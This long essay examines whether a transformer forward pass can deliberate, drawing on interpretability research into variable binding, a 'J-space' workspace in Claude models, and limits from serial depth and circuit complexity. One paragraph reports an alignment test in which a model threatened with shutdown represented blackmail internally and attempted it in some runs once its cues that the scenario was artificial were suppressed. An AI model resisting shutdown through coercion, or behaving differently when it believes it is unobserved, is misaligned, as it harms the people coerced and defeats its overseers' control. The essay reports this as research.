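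The network binds each drink to a character as well as a container, so it can answer "unknown" when a character hasn't seen what went into a container. This is useful for supposing things, but the right answer in these stories is always either the real drink or "unknown", so the network never has to keep a false supposition separate from the facts.

Order labels work less well in longer lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Tim loves. They then copied in the last-position vector from a run where the second person was Ann and the answer was "pie". The layer they chose comes just before the network retrieves the answer. Depending on what the vector carries, the model should give a different answer:

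| What the vector carries | Answer in the original list |
|---|---|
| Position: "the second pair" | jam |
| The name in the question: "Ann" | ale |
| A direct pointer to the word "pie" | pie |

They found all three signals. With 20 pairs in the list, position controlled the answer at the beginning and the end, but explained only about 20% of the answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from pairs near the indicated position, so position seemed to give only an approximate location there. The name and pointer signals were much more precise.

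The need for the pointer is clearest when the question runs the other way. In "Who loves pie?", the answer "Pete" comes before "pie" in the list. Tokens can't attend to later ones, so the vector at "Pete" contains nothing about pie, and no head can find it by searching for "pie". The network must first go from "pie" to a pointer that picks out "Pete", then use that pointer to retrieve the name. "Which route takes 25 minutes?" has the same structure. To distinguish the pointer from the answer, Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied it into the original run from another run whose answer didn't appear in the original list. The model didn't give that answer, but it did when they copied the vector one layer later, after retrieval.

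They also wrote a formula for how the signals combine. Let $Y_i$ be the score for the item in pair $i$, and let the position, name and pointer signals indicate pairs $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$. Then

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,[i = i_R].$$

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The weights on the name and the pointer depend on which pair they indicate. The position term is a bell curve centered on $i_P$, and its width $\sigma$ is greatest for pairs in the middle. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the formula's predictions for a 2-billion-parameter model scored 0.95. A formula that used position alone, with no spread, scored 0.44, which is worse than giving every pair the same probability (0.50).

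These figures don't measure how often models make mistakes in ordinary use. The experimenters made the signals conflict, whereas in a normal run all three indicate the same pair, and the sharp signals can correct the blurred one. Longer text weakens this correction. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the pairs, up to 10,000 tokens in total, the name signal weakened and the position signal almost vanished for the first half of the list, except the first pair. They suggest this could explain why models often miss information in the middle of long prompts.

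Position labels are therefore reliable for two routes. A model that compared twenty routes in one pass might assign a route in the middle its neighbour's travel time, especially in a long prompt.

### Learning to follow assignments

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, tracked how variable binding develops during training. They trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on programs with 16 assignments and a final query. In a shorter program with the assignments "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q", the answer to a query for z is 8. Each answer required following a chain of one to four assignments, and the programs also contained irrelevant chains.

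The network went through three phases in training. At first it learned only to answer with a digit, and got about 12% right. Accuracy then jumped to 56% when it learned to answer with the number in the first line, or sometimes the second. This shortcut often works because long chains tend to start early in the program. Much later, the network got more than 99.9% right on programs it hadn't seen, wherever the answer appeared.

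To trace the final method, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of a chain and copied activations from the changed program into the original run, one place at a time. The number moved along the chain from one assignment to the next through the middle layers, as a lookback at each step would predict. One attention head in layer 8 took part in two different steps of the chain, so the network doesn't have an entirely separate mechanism for each step. (How long a chain the layers allow is a question about serial depth.)

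Wu and colleagues found one set of 10 directions in the residual stream that carries the number and another set of 26 that carries the variable's name. Exchanging only the number part between two programs changed the answer as predicted 92% of the time, and exchanging only the name part did so 87% of the time. These results count against the possibility that the network avoids binding by dedicating a unit to each of the 260 pairs of letter and digit, such as "b is 8", because a single unit would have no separate parts to exchange. In this network at least, the parts have their own effects, which Fodor and McLaughlin thought vectors couldn't provide.

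The network also still uses its old shortcut. When the answer is on the first line, the network sends that number straight to the last position in an early layer, and changing the number there changes the answer more than 80% of the time. The general method overrides the shortcut only when the shortcut would fail. A correct answer on one of these easy programs is therefore little evidence that the network binds values to variables, even though it clearly does so on harder ones.

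### Roles that any word can fill

In the program experiment, letters were always variables and digits were always values. A stricter test lets any word fill any role. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama3-70B sequences of random words, such as "lamp river lamp, coin ghost coin, desk apple". The next word should be "desk", because the pattern is ABA. Under the other rule, ABB, it would be "apple". The model got 95% right, although random words have no useful associations.

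Yang and colleagues traced the answer to three groups of attention heads:

- In early layers, some heads convert each word into its role. At the second "lamp", they attend to the first "lamp" and record that this word is an A.
- In middle layers, other heads continue the pattern of roles and predict that the next one is A.
- In later layers, a third group looks up which word fills the role of A in the last group, and retrieves "desk".

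To separate roles from words, the researchers used pairs of sequences that end in the same word with a different role. "Lamp" is an A in "lamp river lamp" and a B in "river lamp lamp". Copying the output of the early or middle heads from one sequence to the other pushed the model towards the answer that fits the other rule. When they removed the most important heads of any one group, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. In a control test, they had to remove almost all the model's heads to get the same result.

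The outputs of the early and middle heads depend mostly on the role but retain some information about the word, so the roles are not completely abstract. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may be why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others.

### Binding without a decision

None of these experiments involves a choice between options. The models output where Bob lives, what a variable equals or which word comes next. Understanding "the waiter whom the cook hired" also requires binding the hiring to the cook and not the waiter, but the reader need not deliberate. So binding isn't sufficient for deliberation.

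Whether binding is necessary depends on how new the options are. The two-lever evaluator with fixed slots compares predicted outcomes, so it has the mark of comparing and selecting, but it can't handle a third lever without new wiring. The commuter with her new plan needs a binding she can make on the spot. A language model almost always faces new options, as she does, because the routes, levers and moves differ from one prompt to the next. In practice, a forward pass that compares such options has to bind their values somehow.

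These experiments do not fully answer the route question, because the values they use appear in the prompt. Route A's 40 minutes does not, so the network would have to compute that sum and then attach A's label to it. Swapping A's and B's labels should change the answer if the model compares the two times, but not if it only reacts to the word "closed".

### Noisy binding and memorised cases

A system whose binding sometimes fails can still have this mark. People confuse names and numbers too, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that people also remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. The type of error is more informative than its frequency. A model that gives the ninth route the time of the tenth has a general method with imprecise labels, but one that handles "B takes 25" and fails on "25 takes B", because it has only seen 25 as a time, has memorised what usually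 fills each role.

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) investigated what determines which of these a network learns. They trained networks with the same architecture as GPT-2 small on the ABA and ABB task, with one example before each question. To detect general binding, they replaced the part of the example's third vector that marks it as an A with the part that marks it as a B, or the reverse. They then measured the flip rate, the share of prompts where the answer switches to the one the other rule would give.

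The flip rate depended on the variety of the training data. It was close to zero with 200 training examples and reached 100% with 100,000. It was 5% with a vocabulary of 100 tokens and nearly 100% with 500 or more. Even with 100 tokens, training on ten rules instead of two raised the rate to 95%.

In the most informative experiment, Li and Webb restricted which tokens could fill which role during training. With no restriction, the flip rate was 98%. When half of the tokens appeared only as A and the other half only as B, the flip rate fell to nearly zero, yet the networks still scored almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind. The two types of network differed in accuracy only when the test reversed the roles. With a small vocabulary, networks trained with the restriction failed this test and those trained without it passed, but with a larger vocabulary both passed. High accuracy on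 familiar arrangements therefore can't show whether a network has learned general binding or only associations between tokens and roles.

A separate task that matched people with attributes showed the same result more weakly. In this task, the correct completion of "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" is "tall". The flip rate fell from 100% to 44% when each token always filled the same role.

Attention was not essential. Li and Webb also trained a plain feed-forward network without attention, and it reached a flip rate of 100% on both tasks, though it needed about twice as many training steps on the pattern task. How such a network binds values to variables remains unknown.

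The restricted network closely resembles the one Fodor and Pylyshyn warned about, because it handles a token in one role and fails on the same token in the other. They were right that a network's design doesn't guarantee systematicity. But the same design learns to bind when the training data are varied enough, so it doesn't rule systematicity out either. Someone who insists that systematicity must follow from the design alone can still say that transformers don't explain it. That is a requirement for theories of the mind, and a particular trained network can bind without meeting it.

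Li and Webb trained small networks on artificial tasks. These networks developed the heads that convert words into roles, but not the two later groups of heads that Yang and colleagues found in Llama3-70B. A large language model is trained on far more varied text, which should favour general binding for items that appear in many roles, such as names and small numbers. For less common combinations, the safest test is still to reverse the roles. For example, an experimenter could name two routes "Twenty-five" and "Forty", make the first take as many minutes as the second is long in miles, and check whether the model confuses the names with the numbers.

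## A shared workspace that can be reused

Suppose a forward pass has worked out 40 minutes for route A and 25 for route B, and has attached each total to the right route. It still needs a workspace to keep the totals in until it compares them. The workspace must hold its contents until a later step needs them. Many different processes must be able to read those contents, so that A's total can be used in a comparison, a further sum or a sentence about arriving late. The network must also be able to clear the workspace and refill it.

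A store can meet only some of these requirements. A printed timetable holds its contents and anyone can read them, but nobody can replace them. A kitchen timer can be set to a new number, but that number only determines when the bell rings.

### Sloman's memory and the global workspace

The temporary memory Sloman describes is for planning. It must hold at least two structures at once so that a system can compare rival plans, and each structure may have many parts.

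Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, trace global workspace theory to Bernard Baars, who proposed in 1988 that the brain contains many specialised processors, for functions such as vision, language and movement, which work in parallel and largely in isolation. They share results through a common store. The brain selects one piece of information and broadcasts it, and any processor can then act on it.

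The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of the theory, list two signatures of the workspace. The first is ignition, in which brain activity either jumps to a strong state across many regions or dies away about a quarter of a second after a stimulus. The second is limited capacity. The workspace holds only one representation at a time, which is why people concentrating on something else can fail to see a person in a gorilla costume.

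The two accounts differ over how much the store must hold. One item is enough for a broadcast, but a comparison needs two. Someone choosing between the bus and the bicycle could manage with a one-item workspace only if she brought each to mind in turn and some other memory kept the one she wasn't thinking about. A mechanism could therefore satisfy global workspace theory and still lack the memory Sloman described. (Dehaene and Naccache offer the theory as an account of consciousness, but its claims about storage and access can be tested separately.)

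### What the residual stream provides by design

The layers of a transformer all share the residual stream, but sharing alone does not make the stream a workspace. It meets only the first requirement, because what a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

The second requirement is only half met. Every later layer receives the whole vector, but each component responds only to the patterns its weights pick out. For example, layer 20 could write A's total as a pattern to which only one head in layer 25 responds. To be broadcast, the total would have to be in a format that later components share.

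Nothing in a transformer's design makes a layer cancel an old value, so clearing and refilling the workspace depend on training. The design also reserves no space for the current task, since the same residual stream vector carries parts of speech, line lengths and other bookkeeping. Experiments need to test whether a trained model sets aside a small part of the stream that many components read and whose contents change as the task proceeds.

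### Finding the words a model is disposed to say

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for such a part in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because people can usually put into words whatever is in their workspace, the researchers searched for internal patterns that a model is disposed to put into words, then tested whether those patterns had the other properties of a workspace.

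Their tool is the Jacobian lens. If an experimenter nudges the vector at position $i$ in layer $l$, the final vectors at that position and at later ones shift slightly too. A Jacobian is the table of these rates of change, and the researchers averaged it:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\; i,\; j \ge i}\left[\frac{\partial x_j^{L}}{\partial x_i^{l}}\right].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over a thousand passages of ordinary text, over the positions $i$ in each passage, and over every position $j$ from $i$ onwards. To read a vector $x$ from layer $l$, the lens skips the remaining layers, multiplies $x$ by this table and applies the model's own last step:

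$$\text{lens}(x) = \operatorname{softmax}\big(\operatorname{norm}(x J_l)\, W_U\big),$$

where norm is the rescaling that the model does before it multiplies by $W_U$. The result ranks the whole vocabulary by how strongly $x$ tends to make the model produce each token, now or later.

Averaging over many passages separates a general disposition from a one-off effect. A pattern might raise the chance of "eight" in a single prompt for reasons peculiar to that prompt. But if a pattern raises the chance of "spider" across a thousand unrelated passages, the model could express it as "spider" in a suitable context, even if it never does so in the current prompt.

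Each token thus has its own direction in the residual stream at each layer, which Gurnee and colleagues call a J-lens vector. A vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so a sum of enough J-lens vectors could match any activation. They therefore defined the J-space to include only sums of positive multiples of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. Every activation then splits into a J-space component, which is the nearest point in the J-space, and a remainder.

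Older lenses do this less well. The logit lens, which multiplies an early vector directly by $W_U$, gives mostly noise until late in the network. The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer, but it is trained to predict the model's output, so it tends to show the answer early and omit the intermediate steps. On a question that the model answers with "red" by first identifying Mars, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red", while the tuned lens showed "red" almost from the start.

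The J-space behaves like a workspace only at some depths. Gurnee and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the network's depth. Before about layer 38, the lens gives little interpretable output. From there to about layer 92, it shows abstract content that often persists from one token to the next, and in the last few layers it shows only the next token. The researchers acknowledge that the poor results in the early layers may be a fault of the lens, because those layers are furthest from the output.

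### Unspoken steps

Completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" takes two steps, from webs to spider and from spider to eight. In the middle layers, the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

To find out whether the network uses it, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged it for another concept. They measured how much of the vector $v_s$ for "spider" and of the vector $v_t$ for "ant" the activation contained, wrote these amounts as $c_s$ and $c_t$, and swapped them:

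$$x' = x + (c_t - c_s)\,v_s + (c_s - c_t)\,v_t .$$

If $v_s = (1, 0, 0)$, $v_t = (0, 1, 0)$ and the activation is $(3, 0.5, 2)$, the swap gives $(0.5, 3, 2)$. The last number, which stands for everything else in the activation, doesn't change. After this swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated this on 50 such prompts, each time with a random concept of the same kind. The swap produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, and in 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and on Opus 4.5.

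Swapping the concepts took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers, so the network had the concept before it had the answer. If the vector for "ant" simply contained some "6", the two swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The network might also keep a second copy of the concept elsewhere. To check, the researchers averaged activations over prompts that imply each unspoken concept, which gave them a pattern for the concept without using the lens. They then split this pattern into its J-space component and the remainder. The J-space component explained only 10–15% of the pattern's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the much larger remainder changed the answer in 28%, and in 6% when they also held the J-space contents fixed. The network therefore mainly used the small part of the pattern inside the J-space, even though most of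 the information an observer could decode about the concept lay outside it.

The J-space can also hold something unrelated to the text the model is writing. Sonnet 4.5 copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while following an instruction to work out 3² − 2. In the middle of "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" in successive layers. This may be closer to rereading a note than to keeping a number in one's head, because attention can reach the instruction again from every new token.

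A related experiment bears on whether a network can suppose something without treating it as fact, which the rhyme and binding experiments did not test. Sonnet 4.5 was given a piece of JavaScript and told to imagine that the code was Python. "Python" rose sharply in the J-space, but a probe for real Python code that read only the part of the activation outside the J-space stayed near its baseline. Real Python code moved this probe by several standard deviations. The same happened when the model had to imagine a present-tense sentence in the past tense. The network therefore kept the supposition apart from its record of what the text was, at least while reading. The model was not asked to reason from the supposition and then answer a question about the facts.

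### One concept, many readers

To test for a broadcast, Gurnee and colleagues took prompts that ask different things about France, such as its capital, main language and continent, and made the same swap in each, replacing the model's pattern for "France" with its pattern for "China". The model then gave China's capital, language and continent. A pattern used only by the circuit for capitals couldn't have changed the language and continent answers.

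The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four functions for each category. The exchange put the right new answer first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of the 48 with number words. It tended to fail where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space to begin with.

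That is a problem for the route question, which depends on numbers. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the network may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or that the pattern it uses for a number may not match the lens's vector for the corresponding word.

A longer sum shows that the J-space can carry some numbers. Given the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Sonnet 4.5 passes through 21 and 42 on the way to 49. When the researchers replaced 42 with 63 in the J-space, the model's answer shifted towards 70, which is 63 + 7. When they replaced 21 with 63, it shifted towards 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The model therefore used the same number in different later operations, depending on which result it replaced. Replacing the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition apparently takes place outside the J-space.

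The network's weights are also suited to broadcasting J-space contents. In the middle layers, feed-forward sublayers amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, but they do not do this for the patterns that single units write. Certain attention heads copy J-space contents faithfully from one position to another. Gurnee and colleagues planted a concept in the model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything. When they switched off the 1% of heads in these layers that copy J-space contents best, the model named the concept in 9% of trials instead of 54%. Switching off random heads did not lower the rate.

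### Clearing and refilling

On the same sum, the J-space of Opus 4.5 changes its contents at the final position of the prompt as the calculation proceeds. The number 21 reaches the top of the lens's ranking at about layer 71, 42 does so about eight layers later, and 49 gets there only in the final layers. Interventions confirmed the order. Replacing 21 with another number changed the answer only around layer 71, and replacing 42 changed it only around layer 79. (Why a network may need a copy of the same operation in several layers is a question about serial depth.)

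The contents also change from one token to the next. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of words and applied the lens at each comma. After eight animals, the J-space was full of animal words, including some that hadn't yet appeared in the list. When the list switched to colours, the first colour word displaced most of the animal words. In lists made of 20-word blocks, each category stayed for the length of its block and disappeared within a few words of the next. Words survived long stretches of text on the same topic, so the change of topic was what removed them.

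These lists also help interpret the J-space's capacity. At a typical position in the middle layers, about 25 J-lens vectors are active above chance, and together they explain less than 10% of the variance in the activations. Many of these vectors represent aspects of the same topic, so they amount to fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the words in a list were unrelated, the J-space held about six of them at each comma across all the middle layers, but only one or two in any single layer.

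The workspace might just have room for two travel times at once. In another test, the model had to think about citrus fruits and farm animals while copying a sentence, and words for both often appeared at the same token. When a sum replaced the farm animals, its answer and the fruit words rarely appeared at the same token. Where one appeared, the other did too 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control that paired separate prompts. The sum's answer also reached the J-space less often, in 72% of trials instead of 95%.

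A network that must compute A's total while holding B's may therefore do better to put them at different positions. Attention allows this, because a head at the last position can fetch both. Sloman's temporary memory would then consist of the J-space and the stored activations behind it, so the J-space alone would not have to hold every rival plan.

### Options or verdicts

A network could have a reusable workspace but write only conclusions into it. It is harder to establish whether the J-space also holds the options from which a conclusion was chosen.

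In the rhyme experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read the line "The soldier marched into the night," and planned to end the next line with "fight". The lens showed "fight" at the start of that line, and the model then wrote "coming fight". When the planned word was replaced with "light", the model wrote "morning light", so the planned word affected the word before it, as in the rabbit couplet that Lindsey and colleagues studied. The J-space held a target here, but the result gives no evidence of a second candidate.

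The repeat-or-switch experiment comes closer to a decision. The prompt listed past choices between A and B, ending in A, and included a statement that the latest outcome had made the model either happy or sad. The model was instructed to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch, and to answer with one character. Although the prompt named both strategies, the lens mainly showed words like "repeat" in the happy version and words like "switch" in the sad one. Swapping these contents reversed the choice in both versions. The choice therefore depended on what was in the J-space, but the J-space already held the decision to repeat or switch. A rule such as "happy, so repeat" would have put that decision there without estimating what either choice would bring.

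A third experiment shows how the network settles between two readings of a word. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the starting vector of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' vectors, $(1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the activation changed in proportion to $\alpha$, so at $\alpha = 0.3$ it was roughly 30% of the way from B to A. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country's activation and switched abruptly to the other's at a threshold value of $\alpha$. Even with the most ambiguous mixture, the activations for individual sentences settled near one country or the other, and the J-space component did so in earlier layers than the rest of the activation.

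The measurement on the whole activation doesn't use the lens, so it is independent evidence that something changes at the depth where the J-space begins to carry content. The change also looks like the winner-takes-all competition that Sloman called proto-deliberative, because the stronger reading wins before the network has worked out anything about either country. If options competed for the J-space in the same way, the losing option would disappear before the network could evaluate it. But two concepts can coexist there when the task requires both, as the fruit and the farm animals did.

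In one alignment test, a model represented an option that it didn't take. Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned of an executive's affair and of his plan to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage", "threat" and the first part of "blackmail", but the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. The researchers then removed the J-lens vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggest that the network had recognised the scenario as artificial, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. So J-space contents had helped keep the model from acting on an option that was also in the J-space. But the model wrote out its reasoning before it acted, so it may have weighed the option in the text, over many forward passes. "Leverage" might also have appeared only because the emails describe an opportunity for it.

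### Removing the J-space

If the J-space carries flexible reasoning, a task that uses the same information in a routine way should not need the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with two kinds of passages. For passages in Spanish, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. For passages with a fixed line width, they replaced every count in the forties with one in the sixties.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the exchange |
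|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the language changes partway | Yes | Yes |
| Give the number of characters in the line | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | F | S |
| Continue the text with suitable line breaks | Break at the usual place | Break at the usual place |

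The model must register the language to continue writing in Spanish, and must track the line's character count to break the line in the right place. The exchange affected neither task. The character count didn't appear in the J-space when the model only had to continue the text, but it did when a question required it.

The researchers then removed most of the J-space by erasing the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position across a range of middle layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Accuracy on two-hop reasoning fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero when the erasure covered the widest range of layers, while ordinary text prediction changed far less. Among fourteen tasks, the model did almost as well as before on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification, judging grammar, finding the odd one out and extracting answers from a passage. It did much worse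 than the smaller Haiku 4.5 on decoding a cipher, completing analogies, translating, summarising, answering trivia questions and writing sonnets. Performance on grade-school mathematics held up much better when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the written steps replaced part of the J-space's function.

The experiment may not have separated a reactive system from a deliberative one inside a single network. One reason for doubt is that Gurnee and colleagues suggest independence from the J-space as a possible definition of what is automatic in a language model. Under that definition, removing the J-space spares automatic tasks whatever the experiment finds. They also write that they can't predict in advance whether an arbitrary task will need the J-space.

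Two results avoid this circularity because their tests come from research on people. In the first, a sentence implied France without naming it, and the model had to name either that country or a different one. Removing "France" from the first third of the workspace layers did not impair the first task, but in the second it made the model answer "France" about five times as often. Psychologists compare giving a primed answer with avoiding it to distinguish automatic responses from controlled ones. The second result, which is preliminary, uses a version of trace conditioning proposed by Dehaene and Naccache, in which a learner must link two events across a gap. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic adapted it to word lists where the first word determines the last. Removing the J-space impaired the link across longer gaps but not between neighbouring words.

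These experiments find a real split, but it doesn't match the distinction between reactive and deliberative mechanisms. Translation and two-hop recall both need the J-space, even though neither involves choosing between courses of action. Finding the odd one out requires comparing items, but the model can still do it without the J-space. The J-space seems to matter when the network must work out something the text doesn't state and pass it to whatever operation the task requires. That role fits the working memory in Evans and Stanovich's definition of Type 2 thinking better than it fits Sloman's requirements.

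The drinks-machine prompt could provide a more direct test. Suppose a model correctly answers "left" once coffee has fallen to 2 points. If the J-space carries the evaluation, removing the J-space should make the model return to its habitual answer, "right". When coffee is still worth 10 points, habit and evaluation agree, so removing the J-space should not change the answer.

### Objections and replies

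Dehaene and Naccache object that a transformer lacks the recurrent loops that sustain the brain's workspace, so it processes information only "in a reactive mode". They mean that the network runs only when something external sets it going, which differs from Sloman's sense of "reactive". A chess computer that does nothing until its opponent moves is reactive in their sense, yet it can compare thousands of continuations before it replies.

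The missing loops also matter because a loop lets a system refill its workspace any number of times. Gurnee and colleagues reply that a feed-forward network can imitate a recurrent one for as many steps as it has layers, and that after that a model must write intermediate results into its text. Dehaene and Naccache make a similar concession. Without loops, the broadcast runs only from earlier layers to later ones, so a component in layer 20 cannot use what layer 60 writes at the same position during the same pass.

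Their other doubts led to new experiments while the work was in progress. In their first draft, they objected that nobody had shown ignition, and the mixed-country test followed. They also thought 25 concepts was too many compared with the three or four items that most estimates give for human working memory, and experiments with word lists lowered the figure. They still think it is unclear whether the limits resemble human ones.

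Anthropic invited their commentary, which appears with two others in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, wrote one of these. Neel Nanda, who leads research on the internal workings of language models at Google DeepMind, wrote the other. His commentary includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. The replication matters because outsiders can't inspect the activations of Claude models, and it makes the J-space less likely to be a peculiarity of one company's training. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether much smaller models have an equally rich workspace.

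Two of the limitations the researchers list affect the route question. One is that the lens has vectors only for single tokens, so "blackmail" shows up as the fragment "black", and a concept without a one-token name may be missed. The researchers partly addressed this with a second lens, built from passages that lead up to a chosen word. With it, they swapped Tchaikovsky for Beethoven and changed the answer to a question about a composer's nationality from "Russian" to "German".

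The more serious limitation here is that the lens returns a ranked list of words without showing how they relate to each other. A readout containing "A", "B", "40" and "25" would look the same whichever total the network had assigned to each route. Gurnee and colleagues think it plausible that the network adds such structure to its workspace, but their lens can't detect it. An experimenter could look for it by finding A's and B's labels at the two totals, as Feng and Steinhardt did for people and countries, and swapping them while the J-space still holds both numbers.

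## Whether a fixed number of layers rules out deliberation

The lack of loops in a forward pass supports an argument that would settle the whole question without anyone looking inside a network:

1. Deliberation takes as many steps as the problem needs.
2. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers and cannot choose to continue.
3. So a forward pass does not deliberate.

"As many steps as the problem needs" could mean that anyone who deliberates about a particular problem takes the steps that problem requires. A network with 60 layers can do that whenever the problem fits into 60 layers, so it doesn't follow that a fixed number of layers rules out deliberation. The phrase could also mean that a deliberator must be able to take however many steps any problem might require. The conclusion then follows, but it also rules out deliberation in people, who have limited stamina and limited lifespans.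 A chess player who correctly compares two moves has deliberated, even though some positions would take her a thousand years to work through.

In a more defensible version of the argument, deliberation requires flexible time rather than unlimited time. A deliberator spends longer on hard problems than on easy ones, while a forward pass spends the same time on both. The argument then depends on the claim that nothing computed during a pass can make it run longer.

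### Deadlines and control over stopping

A passenger has ten seconds before the doors close to decide whether to stay on the slow train or run for the fast one on the next platform. She estimates both arrival times, compares them and runs. She deliberated, even though she couldn't have thought for longer. The closing doors are outside her, while a network's limit is part of its construction. But a chess program that always looks exactly six moves ahead also has a built-in limit, and it still represents continuations, scores them and uses the scores to choose a move. Searching further in difficult positions would improve its play, but it already compares moves without doing so.

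Layers can also stand in for time steps, as Gurnee and colleagues pointed out in defence of the J-space. A recurrent network run for 60 rounds computes the same results in the same order as a 60-layer network with a copy of its weights in every layer, so it would be strange if only one of them deliberated. The recurrent Sokoban network that Bush and colleagues studied runs exactly three rounds before each move, so a rule against fixed step counts would exclude it too.

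A forward pass can't run beyond its last layer, but it can finish a problem early. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer network to find paths in trees. When the goal is only four steps away, the attention head in the sixth layer doesn't do the job it does on longer paths. The number of steps the network uses therefore varies with the problem, up to a limit.

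Control over when to stop thinking is better evidence of meta-management than of deliberation, which weakens the case for making it a fifth mark of deliberation. To decide whether to continue, a system needs information about how its thinking is going, such as how close two estimates are and how reliable they are. Sloman assigned this monitoring to meta-management and didn't require it for deliberation. Someone who gives every decision exactly one minute manages her time badly, but she still weighs her options during that minute. A forward pass can finish early but has no other control over when it stops. A model that writes text before it answers has something like this control, because it can always write another sentence.

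### Steps that can run side by side

The route question needs only a sum for each route and then a comparison of the totals. With twenty routes, the network can do all the sums at once, then compare all 190 pairs of totals at once and pick the one that is shorter in every comparison. For a journey with a connection, the network can't look up the connecting train until it has worked out when the first one arrives. The number of layers needed therefore depends mostly on how many steps must happen in sequence, rather than on how many options there are.

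Counting layers is a crude way to measure how long a chain a network can support, since it isn't obvious what counts as one layer. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, borrowed a measure from complexity theory instead. They write a computation $f$ as a circuit of simple operations, each of which takes at most two numbers, and define

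$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \in C}\ \text{Length}(P).$$

$C$ ranges over the circuits that compute $f$, and $P$ over the paths from input to output in $C$. Adding eight numbers has depth 3, because four additions can happen at once, then two, then one. The size of $C$ must be at most polynomial in the number of weights, since otherwise a giant lookup table would make every function shallow.

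Finding the shallowest circuit is usually intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the bound is $11{,}322 + 20 \log_2 T$ steps, where $T$ is the number of tokens. That is 11,662 steps at the longest prompt the model accepts, and doubling a prompt's length adds only 20. Each step is a single addition or multiplication, and one lookup by one attention head uses many of them, so the bound is less generous for a question about two routes than it looks.

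### What the TC0 result limits

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved a limit on what a transformer of any fixed depth can compute. The limit concerns a class of problems called TC0, which is defined using threshold gates. A threshold gate turns on when at least a set number of its inputs are on. A problem is in TC0 if circuits of these gates can solve it in a fixed number of successive rounds, however long the input, and the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the input's length.

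If the network stores each number to a precision of order $\log n$ bits for a prompt of $n$ tokens, threshold circuits can imitate each layer in a constant number of rounds. About 10 bits are enough to point to any position in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, and about 20 for a million. A feed-forward sublayer that works on $c \log_2 n$ bits has only $n^c$ possible inputs, so a table of polynomial size can replace it. An attention head adds up contributions from $n$ positions, and threshold circuits can add $n$ numbers in a constant number of rounds. Since the number of layers is fixed, the total number of rounds is also constant.

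It follows that such a transformer can't perfectly solve some problems at every size in one pass. One is deciding whether a list of facts and rules of the form "if A and B, then C" leads to a contradiction. Each conclusion may be needed before the next rule applies, so the work is hard to split up. Another is the general form of AI planning. These results depend on the conjecture that TC0 doesn't contain certain larger classes, such as P, the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps. Most complexity theorists believe the conjecture, but nobody has proved it.

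Greater numerical precision doesn't seem to help. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) finds the same limit even at precision far beyond anything practical.

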